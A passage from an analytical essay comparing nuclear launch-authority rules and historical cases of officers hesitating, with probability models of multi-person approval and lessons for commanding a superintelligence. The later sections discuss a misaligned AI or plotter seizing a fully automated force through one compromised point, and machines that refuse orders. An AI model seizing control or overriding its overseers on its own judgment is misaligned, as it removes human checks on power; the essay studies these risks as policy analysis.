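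Observers disagree about how much this changes. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) expects Munir to have full command over the Strategic Plans Division. Banerji expects the division's head to report to Raza. In response to such worries, Afzal says that the prime minister still chairs the council, the division is still the council's secretariat, and the amendment does not transfer authority to use nuclear weapons to any officer. The Media Line's *Pakistan Elevates General To Lead New Nuclear Command* also says that the council keeps ultimate authority.

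Afzal seems right about the formal rule, but it is less clear that the council can still do its job. When she wrote, the 2010 law still gave a seat to the chairman, whose post had been abolished, so someone had to decide who would get it. If Raza gets it, two of the four military members will be Munir and a general appointed on Munir's recommendation. The other two are the heads of the navy and air force, over whom Munir now has primacy, though Afzal insists that they keep command of their own services. All four may then vote as Munir wants.

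The 2010 law also lets the prime minister, after consulting the council, delegate powers to the chairman of the joint chiefs and the head of the Strategic Plans Division. Whoever replaces the chairman in that clause could receive those powers as well as a vote.

Critics in *Foreign Policy* complained that Pakistan had lost a neutral link between its services. Afzal points out that every chairman since 1998 had been an army officer, which makes the post look less neutral than the critics suggest. Still, the chairman's office was separate from the army chief's, and Pakistan no longer has a separate officer above the three services.

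### North Korea: no known second person

Nobody outside North Korea knows how an order from Kim Jong Un would reach his forces. Lewis and Tertrais relied on a 2013 law that required a final order from the supreme commander. The 2022 law that provides for automatic retaliation also leaves command to Kim alone. North Korea is the only one of the nine that does not claim to require two people at some point in the process. Senior officers might take part in a decision, but there is no sign that any could refuse.

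### Why counts of shared systems differ

The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that most nuclear-armed states have systems that limit any one person's ability to order a launch, "at least in theory", but Wellerstein writes that practically all of them appear to concentrate that authority in one leader. They wrote within two years of each other and used much of the same evidence.

The Union of Concerned Scientists and Wellerstein differ partly because they count different things. The Union, which wants the United States to require several people's agreement, includes people who could obstruct an order in practice, such as India's national security adviser. Wellerstein mostly asks whose agreement makes an order valid. By that standard, he thinks India and Pakistan may work like the United States, and he is sure that China does as long as one man holds both offices.

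The Union of Concerned Scientists quotes Lord Guthrie, a former head of Britain's armed forces, as saying that his ultimate authority was the Queen and that he would have made sure nobody obeyed a prime minister who had gone mad. Britain's rules gave him no right to do this. Blair told the same organisation that a British order goes almost directly from the prime minister to the submarines, which leaves the head of the armed forces little chance to intervene. Former officials also firmly told Lewis and Tertrais that an order does not need codes from the head of the armed forces.

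The two accounts differ in the opposite direction on France, where Wellerstein's diagram shows that two people are needed and the Union of Concerned Scientists says the president can act alone. Wellerstein's diagrams of Russia and Israel also show two people, which seems to conflict with his general statement. Perhaps he means that one leader dominates even where the procedure requires a second person.

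The foreign examples are therefore weaker precedents for American reform than they first appear. Only Israel's rule seems both to require two politicians to agree and to cover cases where one person holds both posts, but the evidence for that rule is poor. Russia may have a real second vote, but the president's subordinates hold it. The councils in India and Pakistan may advise, or may record a decision that the prime minister or the army has already made.

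### The lesson for a superintelligence

Suppose a company's charter required its chief executive and the chair of its board to approve every major order to a superintelligence. The rule would restrain nobody if one person held both posts, as in China, and it would restrain the chief executive very little if he could dismiss the chair and appoint a friend. The charter would have to require different people to hold the posts and give neither any power over the other's appointment. The system would also have to check that two different people had approved the order, because one person with both passwords could approve it alone.

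## Officers and officials who hesitated, objected or refused

Where the rules give nobody a veto over the leader, people often trust that officers would refuse to carry out a terrible order. Six episodes come up repeatedly in support of this hope. None of them involved an officer defying a leader's order to launch, because as far as anyone knows, no leader has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945.

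Most of these episodes were not refusals, though accounts tend to describe them all that way. An officer who refuses disobeys an order that the rules treat as valid. An officer who doubts a warning is judging whether an attack is really happening, which is usually part of the job. An official who tells the forces to check with him before obeying the leader is interfering with the chain of command before there is any order to refuse.

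### Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet submarines left the Kola Bay for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. One of them, B-59, had to surface on the night of 27 October to charge its exhausted batteries while American ships and aircraft were hunting it. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard. In a 1997 talk, which the National Security Archive later published in English, he described aircraft passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and firing more than 300 cannon shells. Searchlights blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who at first couldn't understand what was happening.

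Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, described in 2012 what happened next. Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the tower. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it.

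Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept team on B-59, gave a different account to the journalist Alexander Mozgovoi. In the extract from Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the captain loses his temper and shouts that they will sink the Americans even if they die themselves. He then gets control of himself, consults Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decides to surface.

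Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov was not on the conning tower. Arkhipov was, but in his talk he avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo and did not mention his own part. He was angry that the story had come out. The commanders had also left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962.

The formal rule apparently required two other officers to confirm the captain's order before anyone could fire the torpedo, according to a news account on the National Security Archive's website. Neither Orlov's account nor Ketov's includes the vote described in popular versions, in which Arkhipov alone said no. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov never had to withhold his consent, because he had already persuaded the captain that nobody was attacking them. Arkhipov probably made a difference, as did the man blocking the stairs. The other three submarines also each carried a nuclear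 torpedo, without Arkhipov aboard.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983 when satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that Petrov expected a real American attack to be much larger, since five missiles would provoke retaliation without doing much damage to the Soviet nuclear force. He also knew that the system was new and untested, as Getto (2026) points out in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*.

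Petrov's job was to assess warnings and report them. He had neither the authority nor an order to launch anything. Getto writes that Petrov did not pass the alert up the chain of command, but in other accounts he telephoned his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. He was doing his job well if he made that call, but if he kept quiet, he took a decision that belonged to his superiors.

It is hard to say how much difference Petrov made. Brookings suggests that another officer might have set off a "retaliatory" strike, because prevailing doctrine probably called for immediate retaliation. But Soviet planners had rejected firing on warning, and the leaders would still have had to decide whether to believe the alarm. Petrov spared them that frightening decision, which they might well have made correctly.

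Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general, showed similar judgment that November, when NATO was practising for nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union responded by readying real nuclear weapons. Perroots realised this and advised his superiors not to put real warheads on American systems in reply. Like Petrov, he told his superiors about his doubts. These cases support keeping experienced people between the sensors and the leader, but they are weak evidence of whether such people would defy a leader who had already decided.

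### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering never refused an order either, but his case is closer to refusal. He was an Air Force major who had flown helicopters under fire to rescue the wounded during several tours in Vietnam. In 1973, while training as a Minuteman launch officer at Vandenberg, he asked how he could know that an order to turn his key was lawful and came from a sane president. The procedure required the crew to check that the order was authentic but gave them no way to check anything about the person who had issued it.

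Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), by the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, recounts what followed. The Air Force took Hering off the course and held that he had no "need to know". He told a board of inquiry that his oath as an officer required him to carry out only lawful orders. The board recommended his discharge, and after two years of appeals he left the service and became a long-haul truck driver. Many accounts say the Air Force discharged him, but an article on the history website Bunk says he was forced to retire. He called himself a retiree when he wrote to Rosenbaum, so retirement is probably correct.

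Hering had assumed that some check existed on a president who ordered a launch on a whim, and he wanted to know what it was. Asking changed his life but apparently did not change the launch procedure. Decades later, Bruce Blair told Rosenbaum that nobody had yet answered the question.

Even people who admire Hering may not want launch crews to judge whether a war is justified. Wellerstein thinks most people would agree that the soldier in the silo shouldn't make that decision, and asks who should. A crew underground sees a coded message and knows almost nothing about the crisis that prompted it. To them, an order to retaliate for the destruction of New York might look the same as an order from a president who had lost his mind.

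One crew's refusal would probably not stop a launch. A prompt launch takes votes from two of a squadron's five crews, and the spare crews that let the squadron launch after losing some of its capsules also let it launch if some crews refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each crew has an even chance of refusing, independently of the others, and that nobody tries to cancel a vote. The chance that at least two crews still vote for launch is 26 in 32, or about 81 percent. If the single officer who must pass on the president's order has the same even chance of refusing, the chance of a launch is at most 50 percent, unless someone bypasses him.

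### Schlesinger and Nixon's last days

People who hope for a refusal therefore usually look higher up the chain of command, and their favourite example is an instruction reportedly given by James Schlesinger, Nixon's defense secretary. In the summer of 1974, Nixon was drinking heavily and told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes. Nichols thinks he was probably describing the burden of the office, not making a threat. Schlesinger supposedly told the military to bring any emergency order, especially a nuclear one, to him or Henry Kissinger. A press account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear sentences to ponder* (2016) calls the instruction "completely extralegal".

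The first newspaper reports appeared two weeks after Nixon resigned. As *Time* recounts, an unnamed Pentagon official told *The New York Times* that Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly to block the "constitutional process". This worry sounds more like a fear of troops in Washington than of a nuclear strike. Schlesinger said only that he had made sure there would be no question about the proper chain of command. In 1983 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that Joseph Laitin, who had worked in public affairs in the Johnson White House, had asked Schlesinger in the spring of 1974 whether Nixon could authorize nuclear use without his defense secretary knowing.

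The historian Stanley Kutler didn't believe the story. In History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, he argues that it came from Schlesinger himself, that no document supports it and that no other official has confirmed it. Kutler examined three messages sent to American commanders around the time of the resignation. One, from General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked for increased vigilance. The other two, sent under Schlesinger's name, passed on a greeting from President Ford and promised Ford the department's loyalty. General Bruce Palmer, who received them, told Kutler that Schlesinger's message was insulting because officers did not need a reminder about civilian supremacy.

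Troy (2017), in *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History?*, replies that nobody would write such an instruction down, and says that most historians believe Schlesinger gave it. He is right that the missing paperwork doesn't prove much. The lack of witnesses is a bigger problem, because the instruction could work only if the officers who might receive the president's order had heard it, and Kutler found none who said they had. Schlesinger may well have told Brown to watch for irregular orders, but there is much less evidence that he told officers to hold up a nuclear order. Nixon resigned without giving one, so any such instruction made no difference.

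### Milley in January 2021

General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in Donald Trump's first term, had the Schlesinger story in mind when he spoke to senior officers in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. According to a book by Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, summarised in The Japan Times (2021), Milley told the officers to consult him first if they received an order to attack, including with nuclear weapons. He asked each to say aloud that they agreed, and reportedly regarded their answers as an oath.

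Whether this broke any rule depends on what "consult" meant. The chairman has no command over the forces, but he is normally part of the launch process, so reminding people to include him would have been proper. Telling them to wait for his approval would have given him a veto that no law provides. That September, Milley told the Senate he had met his staff to go over the procedures and that he knew he was not in the chain of command. Trump gave no launch order, so nobody found out how the officers understood their promise.

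If Schlesinger and Milley did what their admirers say, each made himself a second approver of nuclear launches without telling the president. No voter or legislator had chosen either of them for that role. The arrangement could also have delayed the response to a real attack, because officers might have spent some of the few available minutes looking for the secretary or the general.

### The nuclear cases in the Soviet coup of 1991

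During the coup of August 1991, Soviet officers could not be sure whose orders counted. On 18 August the plotters, including the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, confined Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and cut his telephone lines. By most accounts this also disabled his nuclear communication case.

If a launch needed all three case-holders, cutting off Gorbachev left the country unable to retaliate lawfully. The plotters needed only the cooperation of the chief of the General Staff if any two were enough. Some later accounts say that senior commanders privately agreed to ignore any nuclear order from the plotters. That would be the closest any of the six episodes came to a planned refusal, but there is little evidence for it. The coup collapsed within three days, and no one tried to give such an order.

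It would also be odd to call ignoring Yazov disobedience. Every officer in a disputed succession has to disobey someone who claims authority, and those who ignored Yazov would have been loyal to Gorbachev, who was still the lawful president.

### The hearing of November 2017

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. By then, Wellerstein notes, people who hoped someone would refuse such an order were looking to officers such as the head of Strategic Command instead of the secretary of defense. General Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, testified that the military must refuse an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen if he told the president he wasn't ready to proceed, Kehler said he didn't know.

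Wellerstein was not reassured. He thought the witnesses treated the matter narrowly, as a question about the law of armed conflict, and that there was no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted. He also observed that hardly anyone had relied on this legal argument before Trump took office.

The argument is weakest for the strikes a president could order most easily, which are the options already in his book. Military lawyers have reviewed them, so an officer ordered to carry one out would struggle to call the strike itself illegal. He might still argue that starting a war was unlawful, but that depends on facts about the crisis that the president may claim to know better. Officers have even less guidance on orders that are lawful but immoral. A former missile squadron commander told Nichols that his people had learned they could refuse illegal and immoral orders, "but no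 one ever told us what immoral means."

### Whether to rely on refusal

The best argument for informal refusal is that, until Congress or a president changes the rules, only the people who have to pass on or carry out a reckless order could stop it. A president who is unsure whether they will obey may also be less likely to give one. Informal refusal might weaken deterrence only slightly, because senior officers are far more likely to balk at an attack out of nowhere than at retaliation after American cities have been destroyed.

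Like Weaver, Wellerstein worries less about a president who goes mad in peacetime than about a terrible decision in a real crisis, which many officers would think wrong but feel bound to carry out. He suspects that the firmly established habit of civilian control would make them very hesitant to resist. Nichols adds that the president could dismiss anyone who got in the way and appoint a replacement. He writes that "mutiny is not a fail-safe device", and that expecting soldiers to stop a president corrodes democracy.

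Subordinates who use their own judgment can also make things worse. On the day of the B-59 incident, the American destroyer nearest the submarine had orders to drop only practice depth charges, which make a loud bang. A lieutenant on that ship later said that the crew resented this, so they packed hand grenades into toilet roll tubes, which kept them from exploding until the cardboard fell apart near the hull. The sailors exceeded their orders because they thought they knew better, and they helped convince the submarine's commander, who had a nuclear torpedo, that he was under attack.

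These problems strengthen Wellerstein's case for writing a veto down, or else making clear that nobody has one. An informal veto has one practical advantage, because a president can't easily remove its holder when nobody knows who that is. But officers could still refuse a criminal order after Congress gave someone a formal veto, so a country would lose very little by writing one down.

### The cases that nobody remembers

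Six episodes in about sixty years is a small and unrepresentative sample. People tell Petrov's story because he was right. They have no reason to celebrate an officer who had doubts and said nothing, and in most cases they would not know about the doubts. The Soviet submarine commanders kept the B-59 incident quiet for more than thirty years, so other cases may still be hidden, including some in which a subordinate's judgment made matters worse.

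Failed resistance also gets less attention. In 1969 Nixon ordered a secret nuclear alert to frighten the Soviet Union. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, tried to ignore the order, making excuses about exercises and readiness in the hope that Nixon would forget. Laird's stalling was closer to a refusal than anything Petrov did, but Nixon did not forget, and the operation went ahead. According to the press account in Marginal Revolution, one of the bombers, carrying thermonuclear weapons, came dangerously close to an accident.

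Soldiers usually obey, and Getto gives an example. In 1854, during the Crimean War, Lord Raglan sent his cavalry a vague order to stop the Russians from carrying away some guns. He could see from a ridge which guns he meant, but the officers in the valley could see only a fortified battery at the end of a mile of open ground. About 670 men charged it anyway, and 278 of them were dead or wounded within twenty minutes. Armies train people to obey because they couldn't function otherwise, and nuclear forces screen out anyone who seems unlikely to obey. Brookings also warns against assuming that people will always show restraint, although all of its own examples are of people who did.

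The record therefore shows only that people in nuclear forces sometimes notice that a warning is false or that a colleague has panicked. No one knows whether they would refuse a clear, authenticated order from their own leader, and there is good reason to think most would obey.

### The lesson for a superintelligence

Even a small chance of refusal could be worth keeping. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, Torges (2026) argues that armies depend on it. An order to take an island, for example, passes down through many people, each of whom turns it into more detailed orders for others. Nearly all of them obey, but each has some room to question an order, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. A corrupt order from the top therefore meets resistance on the way down, which Torges calls a safety valve.

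Perfectly obedient machines would remove the check provided by people who can hesitate or refuse. Torges thinks this has begun at the bottom of the chain of command, where a single crewed aircraft can direct several drones in place of human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a machine that takes a general order, such as to suppress the air defences in an area, and directs the drones itself. If machines took over every level, the commander would eventually be the only human left. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned AI system could then take control of the whole force by compromising a single point. The danger grows well before that stage, because a plotter has one fewer person to win over each time a machine replaces someone in the chain.

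Nuclear history gives this argument only modest support, because a launch needs few people and there is no known case of them refusing to carry one out. Coups are better evidence. The plotters of August 1991 needed thousands of soldiers to cooperate for days, and they failed partly because officers would not storm the Russian parliament. A commander with an obedient superintelligence might not need those soldiers, or the engineers, clerks and police officers whose cooperation every government now needs.

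The obvious remedy is a system that refuses some orders, and Torges's proposed safeguards include refusals on narrow grounds such as legality. But somebody has to decide those grounds. If the commander can edit them, they won't restrain the commander. If the company that built the system sets them, its managers have a veto over an elected government. This dispute has already started with much weaker systems. By Getto's account, the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to drop safeguards that kept its model out of fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the model removed from military systems. People who think Anthropic was right about those weapons might still not want a company to decide which orders a country's armed forces can carry out.

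Legality is a more neutral standard, but a machine would face the same difficulty as the officers at the 2017 hearing, since many terrible orders are arguably lawful. Copies of one system would also probably all reach the same conclusion about a doubtful order, whereas human soldiers would reach different ones. If the copies wrongly judged a lawful order to be illegal, the entire force would stop at once, and an enemy who learned what triggers a refusal could try to cause one.

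These problems are a reason to keep the grounds for refusal few and public, and to have a legislature set them so that neither the commander nor the manufacturer can change them alone. They are also a reason to keep some people in the chain of command whose cooperation the commander needs. A human officer may well obey a terrible order, but the commander can't be certain of that in advance.

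## What is gained and lost when several people must agree

Requiring several people to approve an order is a more dependable safeguard than hoping an officer will refuse a bad one. But if one of those people is dead or out of contact, it may be impossible to give a valid order.

Nuclear arrangements can be compared as k-of-n rules, under which an order is valid when at least *k* of *n* named holders approve it. The United States has a 1-of-1 rule. Israel has a 2-of-2 rule, if reports are right that the prime minister and another minister must both agree. Russia may have a 2-of-3 rule. TIME's *Where Is the Football?* reported in the early 1990s that Boris Yeltsin's briefcase of controls worked only together with the defence minister's, and that a third briefcase could replace either of them. The Federation of American Scientists, however, considers the purpose of the two briefcases not held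 by the president a mystery. Predelegation is close to a 1-of-n rule, though American commanders could use their authority only while the president could not be reached.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a crisis each holder has a 1 percent chance of approving a wrongful order and a 10 percent chance of being unreachable. These numbers are invented. Suppose also, for now, that each holder's mistakes and absences are independent of everyone else's.

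If *w* is the chance that one holder approves a wrongful order, the chance that at least *k* of *n* holders approve it is the sum, from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*, of

C(*n*, *j*) × *w*ʲ × (1 − *w*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, used the same formula to study organisations that accept or reject projects. Nobody can give a valid order when at least *n* − *k* + 1 holders are out of contact. The formula gives the chance of that too, with *n* − *k* + 1 in place of *k* and the chance of being unreachable, *u*, in place of *w*.

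| Rule | Nuclear example | A wrongful order goes through | Nobody can give a valid order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | United States | w = 1% | u = 10% |
| 2-of-2 | Israel, as reported | w² = 0.01% | 1 − (1 − u)² = 19% |
| 2-of-3 | Russia, on one reading | 3w²(1 − w) + w³ = 0.03% | 3u²(1 − u) + u³ = 2.8% |
| 1-of-3 | Predelegation to three people | 1 − (1 − w)³ = 3% | u³ = 0.1% |

Requiring a second signature makes a wrongful order a hundred times less likely but nearly doubles the chance that nobody can act. The 2-of-3 rule, which requires any two of three people to agree, reduces both risks compared with a single holder, because it still works after losing any one person and nobody can misuse it alone.

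Cryptographers protect secret keys in the same way. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, noted that a key kept in one place is secure but easily lost, while every extra copy makes betrayal more likely. His method gives each holder a piece of the key. For a 2-of-3 rule, the key is the height where a straight line crosses a graph's vertical axis, and each holder knows one other point on the line. Any two points fix the line, while a single point is compatible with every possible key.

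Holders can also have unequal shares. Suppose an order needs three pieces, and the president has two while the defence minister and the chief of staff have one each. The president can then act with either of them, but they can't act without the president. This matches the other reading of the Russian system, in which only the president can start an order. With the same invented numbers, a wrongful order goes through 0.02 percent of the time, and no order can be given 10.9 percent of the time. This arrangement gives nearly all the protection of a second signature, and paralysis is less than one percentage point more likely than under sole authority.

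Sah and Stiglitz also considered members who reject good proposals. If each holder who can be reached has a 10 percent chance of refusing a justified order, the order fails 19 percent of the time with one holder, 34 percent under the 2-of-2 rule and 9.5 percent under the 2-of-3 rule.

Which rule is best depends on how bad each kind of failure would be. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes a president's two possible disasters as failing to answer a real attack and launching in response to a false one. In the worked example, a 2-of-2 rule is better than a single holder only if wrongful orders matter at least nine times as much as failures to act, after allowing for how often each could arise. It is better than the 2-of-3 rule only if wrongful orders matter at least about 800 times as much. Sah and Stiglitz found more generally that a committee should require more approvals when the proposals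 it sees are worse or when approving a bad one would do more harm.

### Holders who make the same mistakes

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the example. People who share command of a nuclear force would probably hear the same briefing, and they may work in the same city. Suppose that in a random half of crises the holders all make the same judgment and are either all reachable or all unreachable, and that in the other half they are independent. Under the 2-of-2 rule, the chance of a wrongful order is then 0.505 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if the holders were always independent.

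| Rule | A wrongful order goes through | Nobody can give a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.51% | 14.5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.51% | 6.4% |
| 1-of-3 | 2.0% | 5.1% |

The second signature now halves the risk of a wrongful order instead of dividing it by a hundred. Even if the holders judged alike in only a tenth of crises, the risk under the 2-of-2 rule would be 0.11 percent, eleven times the risk with independent holders. If they always judged alike, every rule would give the same result as having a single holder.

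A false warning that convinces one of the people who must agree may convince them all. Ministers who owe their jobs to the same leader may approve whatever he wants, and frightened people may all choose whatever seems likely to end the danger soonest. Briefing each person separately would help against false warnings but not against loyalty, which depends on who can dismiss whom.

The people who must agree may also depend on whoever manages the codes. According to The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button*, Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff during the 1991 coup, later said he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off, which made all three briefcases useless. If that is true, one general suspended whatever rule set how many briefcase holders had to agree.

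AI systems provide some of the clearest measurements of shared error. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models approving or rejecting items such as mathematical solutions and computer programs. When one model judged the same item several times, its errors were almost perfectly correlated, and a majority of three answers was barely better than one. Models from different families did better, but among those with openly available weights, errors still had an average correlation of about 0.6. By the paper's formula, if each committee member is right 80 percent of the time and errors have that correlation, the majority will be wrong about 14 percent of the time, however many members vote.

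Ministers may soon consult language models. If two people who must agree on a decision take advice from the same model, they in effect share one adviser.

Li and Hai also show that a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence for a proposal than a split vote if members' judgments are more closely correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. For example, a fake attack designed to fool everyone might leave no doubters, while a messy real one would leave a few. But in their tests, only about 18 percent of the improvement over simple majority voting came from accounting for correlation. The rest came from choosing a threshold to suit how harmful each of the two errors would be.

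### How groups decide

The arithmetic is for holders who judge separately, but they would probably talk to each other first. Some evidence suggests that discussion does not calm a group down, though many people expect it to. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that push people towards conflict. The biases were taking bigger risks when losing, assuming that whoever hurt you meant to, and undervaluing an offer because an opponent made it. Groups were just as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a hierarchy, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. Joshua Kertzer added in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn't just one man making call?* (2022) that groups may be even more willing than individuals to take risks when facing a loss.

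The experiments took place online, so they are weak evidence of how ministers would behave when missiles are on the way. They also tested what groups decide together, whereas a rule requiring everyone's consent lets one doubtful person stop an order, so they are better evidence against relying on discussion than against a veto. If there is time, each holder could record a decision before hearing the others, which would keep their judgments more independent.

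Sharing responsibility can also make people careless. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's reasons: the guards may fail together, leave the work to one another, or take more risks because they feel safer. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds further drawbacks, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team, but says none of these arguments rules out a substantial benefit from more guards.

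The same reply seems right for command. Two holders might each check orders less carefully because they expect the other to catch any mistake. In the worked example, each holder's chance of approving a wrongful order would have to rise from 1 percent to 10 percent before the pair was as dangerous as one careful person. Under the 2-of-3 rule, the limit is about 6 percent. Holders could become that careless, particularly if approval becomes routine, but smaller lapses would not cancel the benefit. Wellerstein thinks small groups may be more prone to groupthink, while larger ones may become unworkable as each member leaves the responsibility to the rest.

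### Falling back on one person

A rule can require several people to agree in normal conditions but let one person act when the others can't be reached. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter included such a provision in their proposal. It gives an enemy less reason to kill one of the people whose agreement is required.

If the president can act alone when the others are unreachable, anyone who wants him to act alone has a reason to remove them. Suppose a president needs the vice president's consent except when the vice president is unreachable, which happens 10 percent of the time. If the chance of a wrongful order is 1 percent when the president acts alone and 0.01 percent when both must agree, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11 percent. That is roughly a ninth of the risk under sole authority. But a president who can have the vice president's telephone cut off can act alone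 whenever he wants, which brings the risk back to 1 percent. A foreign attacker might also cut the others off, either by accident or to face a single panicked leader.

When someone who must approve an order is unavailable, using a substitute is usually safer than requiring fewer approvals. If the vice president is missing, the Speaker could give the second approval, so that an order still needs two people. The third Russian briefcase worked this way, according to TIME. The state would need to rely on one person only when no substitute could be reached, and somebody other than the president should confirm that this is the case.

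The rule must also distinguish silence from refusal, since a president might describe a hesitating colleague as unreachable. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on authorization in groups, accepts that an emergency may justify a lower threshold, but calls for a record of the reason, when the exception expires, and any later approval or remedy. Such a record would be useful for most emergency orders, but it can't undo a nuclear launch.

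### What eighty-one years without a wrongful launch can prove

Nobody has wrongfully launched a nuclear weapon since Truman took control of the American bombs in August 1945, about 81 years ago, and people who trust one of these rules often cite that record in its favor. If wrongful launches happened at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be *e* to the power −81*r*, which is 5 percent when *r* is about 0.037. So at 95 percent confidence, the record is compatible with any rate up to about one wrongful launch every 27 years.

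Comparing rules is even harder. Lewis and Tertrais trace Israel's two-minister rule to 1967, so it has gone about 59 years without a failure, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5 percent a year. In the worked example, two independent holders are a hundred times less likely than one to approve a wrongful order, but the records of Israel and the United States couldn't show even a difference that large.

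The rate has probably not been constant either. If nearly all the danger comes in severe crises, the number of crises matters more than the number of years. After ten such crises without a wrongful launch, the chance per crisis could still be as high as 26 percent. Close calls provide more information, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2019) suggested starting with a mathematical assessment of the close calls in the Cuban crisis. But somebody would have to judge how close each one came, and the witnesses disagree about what happened aboard B-59.

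The risk could be far smaller than 3.7 percent. The record is too short a basis for choosing between the rules, so the case for dividing command has to rest on reasons to expect human error.

### The balance for a superintelligence

The commanders of a superintelligence would often have more time to decide than a president under nuclear attack, who may have only minutes. An order to restructure an economy or design a new weapon could wait until everyone who had to agree could be reached, which would reduce the risk that someone's absence left the group unable to act.

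Seizing command of a superintelligence would also be worth more than seizing command of a nuclear arsenal. A president with sole control of the arsenal would still need people to run the country, but a person with sole control of an obedient superintelligence might not. This would make it more tempting to give a wrongful order, and perhaps lead more people to try to steal the power to give one.

Suppose each holder's chance of being unreachable falls to 1 percent while the chance of approving a wrongful order rises to 5 percent. A single commander then approves a wrongful order 5 percent of the time and can't act 1 percent of the time. If four of five holders must agree, those chances fall to 0.003 percent and 0.1 percent. Five people would be slower, however, and might argue for days. The figures also assume again that the holders fail independently of one another, and a superintelligence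 could easily undermine that independence. If all five learned about the world from the system they commanded, one error in its reports could mislead them all.

Different orders could also require different numbers of approvals. Four might be sensible before the system did something irreversible, while one or two might be enough to pause a dangerous project, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm. Reviewing orders would also take time, and Sah and Stiglitz point out that how much depends on the sequence of review. If the second reviewer sees only the orders that the first has approved, the pair will reject the same orders as a two-person committee requiring unanimity, with less work.

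The argument against requiring several people to agree is that a rival's system might act faster than they can. It might disable the country's data centres while three officials were still joining the call, and a rule that had prevented many bad orders would then have led to the country's defeat. A rival who knew that an order needed every holder's approval could also block it by bribing or frightening just one of them.

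This argument is serious, but it supports a single commander only in a fairly narrow case. If an attack lasts seconds, one person is also too slow, and the defence would have to rely on instructions that several people could have approved beforehand. If it lasts hours, two of three holders can usually be reached. A single commander has the advantage when the attack lasts minutes and the instructions don't cover it. Nobody knows how common that case would be. Nuclear states can respond slowly because their submarines survive a first strike. If a superintelligence has no such reserve, losing those few minutes could matter more than it does for a nuclear power.

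## Proposals to apply nuclear safeguards to the command of AI

Writers who want to bring nuclear practice into the command of AI tend to recommend two sorts of measure together. One sort protects the commander's control, as a coded lock does by stopping everyone else from using the weapon, and the other binds the commander, as a required second signature does when it stops his order. Either may help against a thief, a hacker or a disloyal engineer, but only a measure that binds the commander will help if the commander is the danger.

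### Torges's three groups of safeguards

Torges doubts that armies will decline to build forces that a few people can command through machines. Such a force could grow, without anyone planning it, out of many separate decisions to get more capability for less money, since autonomous systems don't tire or freeze under fire. Once one country had automated its forces, its rivals might feel they had to follow. Torges therefore looks for ways to make concentrated control safer, and takes three groups of safeguards from nuclear command.

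He uses "integrity of command" to mean that the force acts only on genuine orders. The tools are cryptographic authentication and stronger protection for the systems that carry the commander's authority. In a typical scheme, the commander signs each order with a secret key, and every machine checks the signature before acting. A hacker who gets into the radio network can't forge an order, and changing a real one invalidates its signature. Each order also needs a date or serial number so that an enemy can't record an old order to attack and send it again. None of this restrains the person who has the key, whose order to arrest the parliament would also carry a valid signature.

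Containment is meant to limit a catastrophe that would otherwise be total. It limits how much of the force any one point in the network can reach, and it avoids weaknesses that all the parts share. Nuclear submarines already have some of this protection, because a rogue crew could at most fire the missiles on its own boat.

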